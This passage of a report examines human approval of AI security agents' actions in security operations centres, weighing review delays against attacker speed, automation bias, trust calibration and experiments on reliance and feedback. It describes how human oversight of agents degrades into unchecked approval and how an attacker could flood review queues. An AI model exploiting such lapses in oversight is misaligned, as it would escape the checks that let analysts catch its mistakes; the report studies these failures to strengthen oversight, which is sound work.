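When an analyst is working near capacity, a modest saving in review time greatly reduces the delay. In the ContextBuddy test, selecting the evidence for participants cut their average time per alert by 24%. If a working analyst gained as much, her capacity would rise from 16 to 21 alerts an hour. With 14 alerts arriving each hour, her average time to reach a decision would fall from 30 minutes to about 8.5.

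That test supports only a rough guess about working analysts, because nearly all the participants were beginners.

If an analyst has to check the agent's evidence before she approves an action, the time she needs also limits the speed that Google claims for its agent. At 5 minutes per check, she can approve or reject at most 12 actions an hour, no matter how fast the agent is.

An analyst could also work faster by checking less. The telecommunications analysts who had 1.35 seconds per alert agreed no better than chance, though haste may not have been the cause. A trial of an assistant therefore needs to measure missed attacks as well as speed, preferably on a live queue where analysts are under pressure from waiting alerts.

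### How fast attackers move

CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest took 27 seconds. The press release for the same report describes an intrusion in which data started leaving the network within four minutes of first access (CrowdStrike, 2026).

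An analyst who gets 14 alerts an hour would decide, on average, a minute after the average intruder had broken out, even if detection and execution took no time. At 8 alerts an hour, she would usually have time to spare. But no approval process could be fast enough for the 27-second breakout.

More recent reports also describe very fast attacks. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described an attack that went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes. In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), a CrowdStrike executive says that attackers using AI agents now complete full intrusions in minutes, with 26 tracked in 30 days. Individual cases and a count don't show how much the average has changed since 2025.

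Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and then hand their access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google Cloud's incident-response business Mandiant, reports that the median time between the first access and this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

The second group may attack well after the 22-second hand-off. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, and the second group uses them when it chooses. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. In one of these, about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. That attack ended with destroyed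 backups and ransomware, but an analyst who took 30 minutes to approve isolation could still have stopped it.

Many intruders stay hidden for much longer. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days before discovery, and 122 days for espionage. Help Net Security reports that organisations that discovered the intrusion themselves took about nine days. A 30-minute wait for approval adds about 0.2% to nine days, so these organisations would gain far more from better detection than from removing the analyst.

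Both companies sell products or services for responding to attacks, so they gain if customers worry about speed. Mandiant's figures come from breaches it investigated, which leaves out attacks that defenders stopped without outside help. CrowdStrike's breakout times cover only intruders who reached a second system. CrowdStrike links the shorter breakout times to AI, but Mandiant says that most successful intrusions still resulted from human and systemic failures.

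Mandiant advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as high-priority signs of a coming attack, and to remove the intruder before hands-on activity begins. Under the L2DHF assumptions, an analyst who gave every normal alert the 4.5 minutes meant for a critical one would review about 10 an hour instead of 48. At that rate, a SOC would need more analysts to follow Mandiant's advice, or would have to let software contain some infections before anyone reviews them.

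### Human operators against automated defenders

Automated defenders can act within seconds, but they also act on false alarms. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) compared them with people on a cyber range, a network of virtual machines for security exercises. The range had 37 machines, simulated office workers and an automated attacker. In each two-hour run, a defender could power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

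The software defenders checked for new events every 30 seconds. One followed a fixed rule and responded to every sign of an attack on a machine. Two were reinforcement-learning agents trained in a simulator. One of these agents was trained with deliberate errors in its observations so that it would learn to cope with false alarms. Five people with experience analysing logs did the same task using a dashboard and a web form, three against a direct attacker and two against an exploring one.

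The score is the total cost of compromised machines and of the defence over all the 30-second steps, so a lower score is better. All the results below come from runs with simulated workers.

| Defender | Exploring attacker: total (attack + defence) | Direct attacker: total (attack + defence) |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 (10,875 + 0) | 2,883 (2,883 + 0) |
| Fixed rule | 12,157 (2,050 + 10,107) | 9,525 (1,479 + 8,046) |
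| Learning agent | 14,270 (1,815 + 12,456) | 13,205 (1,435 + 11,770) |
| Learning agent trained with errors | 8,597 (3,032 + 5,565) | 5,812 (1,655 + 4,157) |
| Human operators | 2,875 (1,806 + 1,069) | 2,956 (2,141 + 815) |

Against the exploring attacker, the operators kept the attack cost as low as the best software did, and their defence cost was less than a fifth of any automated defender's. Against the direct attacker, they did slightly worse on average than a defender who did nothing, and only one of the three operators did better. This attacker compromised few valuable machines, so almost any defence cost more than it saved.

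This result depends on the weights in the score. Against the direct attacker, the operators would have beaten doing nothing if attack damage had counted about 10% more. The best software agent would have done so only if attack damage had counted about 3.4 times as much.

Nyberg and colleagues report costs but no response times. The direct attacker did more damage against the operators than against any automated defender, possibly because the operators reacted more slowly or chose to leave some compromised machines running.

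A slower defender can still win because a mistaken response can lose more points than a delay. The defender loses 7 points per step, or 14 a minute, while an intruder controls the payroll server. If it needlessly powers that server off with an hour left, it loses 5 points in each of the remaining 120 steps, or 600 in total. It would lose the same number from about 43 minutes of intruder control.

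Mistakes were especially harmful because the defenders had no command to turn a machine back on or unblock it. In a company, an analyst could reconnect a healthy server after a few minutes, which would make fast automatic action look better than it does here. The operators also had only one network to watch and no queue of unrelated alerts. The study is therefore evidence that human judgement helps, at least with two or three people per attacker, but it doesn't measure the harm done by waiting for a person.

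### Keeping people without the delay

One option is to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Suppose the system proposes 14 actions an hour, and 4 of them, such as wiping a server, need approval. If the analyst drops other work whenever one of these arrives, she decides on it in 5 minutes on average instead of 30. The other 10 actions go ahead at once, and any mistakes among them remain in effect until she reviews them, about 40 minutes later on average.

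The SOC has to consider an action's consequences as well as its technical effect when judging whether the action is reversible. Software can reconnect the backup server in seconds, but the company may still have lost that week's backup.

The system can also contain a threat first and let an analyst review the case afterwards. A slow review then keeps healthy machines isolated for longer instead of giving the attacker more time. The table compares this approach with an approval gate and a five-minute veto for an analyst who receives 14 cases an hour. It assumes that she always judges correctly and that isolation and reconnection are immediate.

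| Arrangement | Delay before isolating a real intruder | Average outage for a healthy server |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before isolation | 30 minutes on average | None |
| Isolation first, review afterwards | None | 30 minutes |
| Isolation after 5 minutes unless she vetoes it | Up to 5 minutes | 25 minutes |

Isolating first is worthwhile only when the evidence is strong enough. On the cyber range, the penalty per step is 2.5 points for blocking the payroll server's traffic and 7 for an intruder. If isolation would stop all the damage, it loses fewer points on average than waiting when the chance of a real intruder is above 2.5 / 7, or 36%. For powering the server off, the threshold is 5 / 7, or 71%. The classifier described at the beginning produced about 100 false alarms for each real alert, so its alerts would fall far short of both thresholds.

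This calculation assumes that damage builds up steadily. If an intruder could copy the whole customer database in the first few minutes, isolating the server might be worthwhile on weaker evidence, because reconnecting it is easy but nobody can recall stolen data.

Containment also needs careful engineering. The first version of Nyberg and colleagues' blocking command also cut the machine's connection to the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on that machine. Some commands never ran because the event queue was full, but the software treated them as successful. The simulated workers switched machines back on after the defender had powered them off, until the researchers disabled that behaviour. An automatic system should therefore keep a monitoring connection open, confirm that the isolation worked, and tell the machine's users why they have lost access.

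With a time-limited veto, the system announces an action and carries it out after a few minutes unless someone objects. This limits the delay but gives little protection when the analyst is busy. At 8 cases an hour, she would finish about half of her reviews within five minutes, but at 14 she would finish only about 15%, so the system would carry out most of its mistaken actions. She could also meet the deadline by approving cases without checking them properly, a form of automation bias.

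A SOC also has to decide what happens when nobody responds. Under the Microsoft setting described earlier, an unanswered request counts as rejected, which protects healthy machines but leaves a real intruder in place. Under a veto, the action goes ahead unless someone objects. A SOC could use both defaults, isolating a laptop if nobody objects within five minutes but wiping a server only after someone has approved it.

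## What human involvement does to trust

Requiring human approval protects a network only if the analyst checks what she approves. Whether she does depends partly on how much she trusts the system, and that trust changes as she works with it. She may stop using the system just after watching it make a bad mistake, or assume it has improved after she has spent a month correcting it.

### Stated trust, reliance and calibration

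Stated trust is what people report in interviews or surveys. Reliance is what they do, such as accepting a system's verdict, running a command it suggests or handing it a whole case. Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. In practice, people with calibrated trust accept the system's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

Suppose an AI agent labels 1,000 alerts "attack" or "harmless", and an analyst reviews every label. The figures are invented.

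| | Label was right | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst accepts it | 930 | 30 |
| Analyst rejects it | 20 | 20 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong labels she accepts, here 30 of 50, or 60%. Under-reliance is the share of right labels she rejects, here 20 of 950, or about 2%.

The reviewer misses most of the agent's mistakes, even though the share of labels she accepts (96%) closely matches the share the agent gets right (95%). Her review also doesn't raise overall accuracy, because she corrects 20 wrong labels and makes 20 right ones wrong. It could still be worthwhile if the labels she corrected were missed attacks and the right ones she changed were harmless alerts.

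A SOC needs all four numbers to see this, so it again has to use staged attacks or other cases with a known answer. The university SOC's draft-reuse scores, for example, measured only reliance.

Surveys measure only stated trust. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports on a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents to SOCs and so benefits if they want more autonomous tools. A quarter of respondents worried about the effects of incorrect AI investigations or actions. About 23% wanted a system that investigates from start to finish on its own, and another 22% wanted one that does so with human approval. These answers don't show how often the respondents check a verdict before accepting it.

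### How checking turns into routine approval

Careful checking rarely benefits the analyst who does it. If an agent is wrong once in 100 verdicts and each check takes 5 minutes, she spends more than eight hours checking for each mistake she finds. Missed attacks are much rarer. In the SOC where one alert in 10,000 is real, an agent that missed a tenth of the real attacks would wrongly close about one alert in 100,000. An analyst who reviewed 100 alerts a day would see one of these about once every four years. In the meantime, nearly every approval she gave without checking would be correct, and she would get through her queue faster.

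People also become worse at noticing things that seldom appear. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 24 volunteers from a US Air Force base and the surrounding area. They watched a scrolling display of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes, and had three seconds to press a key whenever a new entry exactly matched one already in the same column. The researchers varied how fast new entries arrived and how many updates contained a match.

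| Matches detected | 8 updates a minute | 16 updates a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Match in 20% of updates | 89% | 77% |
| Match in 5% of updates | 89% | 56% |

Rarity made almost no difference at the slower pace but cut detection by about 21 percentage points at the faster one. Speed and rarity each had a statistically significant effect overall, but with only six people in each group, the evidence that rarity does more harm at high speed fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). Detection also dropped from about 80% in the first half-hour to 69% in the last ten minutes. The fast, rare condition is closest to a busy SOC, but its matches were still 500 times as common as real attacks were among the alerts in the SOC above.

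*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested lower attack rates in a simulated office job. Each participant handled 300 email interactions, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer. Each person in the 1% group faced only about three attacks, so the experiment is better evidence about the group than about any one person.

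A filter that removes most attacks makes the person reviewing the remaining alerts more likely to miss the attacks that get through, an effect the researchers call a "prevalence paradox". An attacker could make this worse by flooding the queue with harmless alerts, which would both raise the pace of review and make real attacks a smaller share of the alerts.

Neither experiment gave people a machine's verdict to accept, so neither measured automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. This bias probably adds to the problem of missed rare targets. A "harmless" label gives a tired analyst one more reason not to look, and as an agent improves, its mistakes become rare targets too.

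A SOC could respond by planting cases with a known answer. If an analyst reviews 95 ordinary verdicts and 5 deliberately wrong ones each day, at least 5% of what she sees is wrong, and the SOC can measure her over-reliance directly. At 5 minutes each, the planted cases take 25 minutes of her day. The software would have to keep them out of the training data and prevent their approval from affecting the network. Neither experiment tried planted cases, so we need to test whether they would also help analysts catch real mistakes.

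### Security decisions with and without a language model

People can rely on AI advice too much even when it improves their results on average. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) explored this in *LLMs in Cybersecurity* with two focus groups of master's students with cybersecurity backgrounds. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model they liked. Both groups did two easy, two medium and two hard tasks on topics from a basic security certification.

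The aided group did better on the easy tasks. The largest gap was on a legitimate email, which 88% of the aided students recognised as legitimate, compared with 18% of the unaided students. Both groups did well on the other phishing questions. The aided students also ranked six passwords closer to the correct order and consistently answered the medium-difficulty multiple-choice questions correctly.

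Results on the hard tasks were mixed. Aided students more often made the sensible choice of matching automated response systems with attacks that flood a service. But they also tended to recommend redundancy (spare systems) against long-running targeted intrusions, where it offers limited protection. Several aided students also chose the wrong answer to a question where "threat intelligence sharing" was correct.

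Pekaric and colleagues suspect that fluent advice hid a lack of understanding. That is plausible, but they didn't test the model alone, so a wrong answer could mean that a student accepted bad advice, ignored good advice or didn't ask. Some students chose to answer the more demanding questions without the model. The results therefore don't show how often students were right or wrong to accept its advice.

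The aided students' proposals were also more alike. For example, 90% suggested multi-factor authentication and 90% suggested password managers. Some unaided students suggested measures that no aided student did, such as fingerprint login. If two analysts consult the same model about an alert, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

The aided students' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their psychological resilience, as measured by a short questionnaire. In the unaided group, the correlation was 0.49 and not significant. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that language models help resilient people most, but the aided students' resilience scores had a standard deviation of only 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30. The correlation therefore depends on differences of a point or two among ten people.

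The unaided students were also older, with an average age of 31 compared with 27 for the aided students, and both groups came from a convenience sample. The researchers describe the work as exploratory. Its results are a reason to test hard cases separately from easy ones, but the study is too small to show how much a language model helps or harms working analysts.

### When people helped AI agents in a competition

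People can lose trust in an assistant and still follow most of its suggestions. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour university contest in which teams solved security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text called flags. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant that recorded their conversations.

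After the contest, participants expected less of AI and trusted its output less than before. They complained of flawed reasoning, invented details and code that didn't work. Yet the logs show that they relied on it heavily. Most had said beforehand that they preferred to understand a suggested command fully before running it. During the contest, they typically replied with a command's output 23 seconds after the assistant suggested the command, and they explicitly rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions.

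Such a low rejection rate doesn't prove over-reliance, because many of the commands may have been right and people could have ignored bad ones without saying so. A wrong command in a contest also wastes little more than time, whereas one in a SOC could disconnect a server. Still, a survey alone would have been misleading about how these people used the assistant.

Human input helped when it gave the AI something it lacked. The person who wrote the puzzles reviewed some of the logs and found that strong players supplied hypotheses, error messages and observations. One team told the assistant that the delays in a server's replies seemed deliberate. Weaker players often just passed messages between the assistant and their computer, and on hard puzzles they kept pursuing ideas that couldn't work. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those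 with little.

Tang and colleagues also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 puzzles. The best one solved 12 and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Its developers then returned to the five it had failed, with a person who could step in. They solved two more, which raised the agent's score to 5,700 and moved it into first place. Puzzles were worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points, so the two additional puzzles were one easy and one medium.

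In one of them, the agent had to find a password in a program that opened a window, but its environment had no display. It used up its budget trying to run the program. A person told it to study the code instead, supplied a word list that a firewall had blocked, and later prompted it to look at more of the code. The agent did the rest of the analysis itself.

The agent's developers ran this demonstration, and they knew which puzzles it had failed. They didn't compare human help with another unaided attempt, although the agent had already had up to three tries at each puzzle. The puzzles also involved breaking into systems. A correct flag showed at once that the advice had worked, whereas an analyst who redirects an investigation of the backup server may wait months to learn whether she was right.

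The case does suggest a better use of an analyst's attention than approving every step. A SOC's software could notify her when an agent repeats the same query, can't open a file, or has used half its budget without finding new evidence. She would then have a specific problem to solve, which would also give her more reason to look closely.

### How a little control changes reliance

People rely on a system more when they can change its output, even if only slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

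| What participants could do to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| First experiment (288 people): nothing | 32% |
| First experiment: change 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| First experiment: adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Second experiment (816 people): nothing | 47% |
| Second experiment: adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Second experiment: adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
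| Second experiment: adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised the share who chose the model by 21 percentage points, even though an adjustment that small can do very little to reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles. People who had this option and chose the model moved its forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average.

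The effect lasted after people had seen the results. In a third experiment, with 818 people, some participants could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round and others had to accept them unchanged. For the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to hand the job entirely to the model, compared with 12% of the others. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, though everyone had the same model. Part of this difference may be because the other participants made no forecasts of their own, so they never saw how inaccurate their own forecasting was.

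Dietvorst and colleagues replicated the main result with a different forecasting task. In another experiment, they let people adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles. This raised the share who chose the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%. Control therefore appeals to people whether the forecasts come from an algorithm or another person. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also lists a desire for agency among the reasons people avoid algorithms.

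People don't always start out suspicious of algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues may explain some of the apparent conflict, since most of their participants chose an algorithm until they had seen it make mistakes. Analysts in a SOC regularly see an agent's mistakes, so they may be more like the participants who had seen the algorithm's mistakes.

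Relying on the model was sensible in these experiments because it forecast more accurately than the people did. In the second round of the third experiment, participants who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, against 18.2 for those who used only the model's forecasts and 17.9 for those who adjusted them within limits. A SOC can't assume that its agent is better than its analysts. If analysts recognise a type of attack that the agent misses, relying on the agent more will let more of those attacks through.

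A sense of control can therefore raise reliance without improving the system. The participants changed individual forecasts, but those changes did not alter the model. If a vendor adds "right" and "wrong" buttons to its product but only stores the clicks, analysts might accept more of the agent's verdicts even though it makes the same mistakes as before.

That is an extrapolation from the experiments, in which people's control was slight but always real. A SOC can reduce the risk by telling analysts exactly what each kind of feedback changes, and when.

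### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

Feedback that changes a policy can make it worse, and people may not notice. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. Each person trained an agent that moved around a small grid, collecting balls of some colours while avoiding lava and balls of other colours. In each of five rounds, the participant watched the agent and corrected its moves. The software then picked whichever pre-trained policy agreed best with the corrections so far.

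The four groups differed in what they saw after each update:

- 69 people saw only a notice, and the software adopted the update automatically.
- 62 watched the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- 76 watched them on a random board.
- 73 watched them on a board where the two policies' scores differed most.

The last three groups could accept or reject each update, and the researchers correctly warned them that an update might make the agent worse. In the group that saw only a notice, 74% of updates improved the agent's play on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its play on average across 18 boards.

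People who watched the corrected board were good at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. But when an update made the agent worse overall, they judged it correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. The group that saw the board with the largest difference was right 72.7% of the time.

After correcting the agent's verdict on the Sunday backup, an analyst could easily make the same mistake by replaying only that alert and not the altered copies described earlier.

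Solomon and colleagues measured stated trust and reliance separately. After the last round, participants rated the agent's skill against their own, then chose whether they or the agent would play for a bonus. The group that had seen the largest differences rated the agent higher than the corrected-board and notice-only groups did. It also let the agent play most often, although only the difference from the random-board group was statistically significant. In the largest-differences group, people who let the agent play had trained better agents than people who played themselves. There was no such gap in the other groups, so their reliance had little to do with how good their agents were.

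Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how useful the displays were. The three groups that saw a comparison were about equally satisfied overall, and people who watched the corrected board rated it highest for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A SOC that asked analysts which display they preferred might choose the one that hides harmful updates.

The experiment used a simple game, and its participants weren't experts in the task. The software also needed the true score to find the most revealing board, and a SOC has no such score for ordinary alerts. Instead, the SOC could run both versions of an agent on stored alerts and show analysts the ones where the verdicts differ. The comparison could also include the held-out attacks that the team replays before releasing an update.

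Neither these trust experiments nor the defence experiments described earlier put people in charge of an autonomous agent that defends a network. A useful trial would have working analysts supervise such an agent through staged attacks, some of which it handles badly. The researchers would record every override and ask separately how much the analysts trusted the agent. They would then install an update that makes the agent worse and see whether the analysts override it more often.
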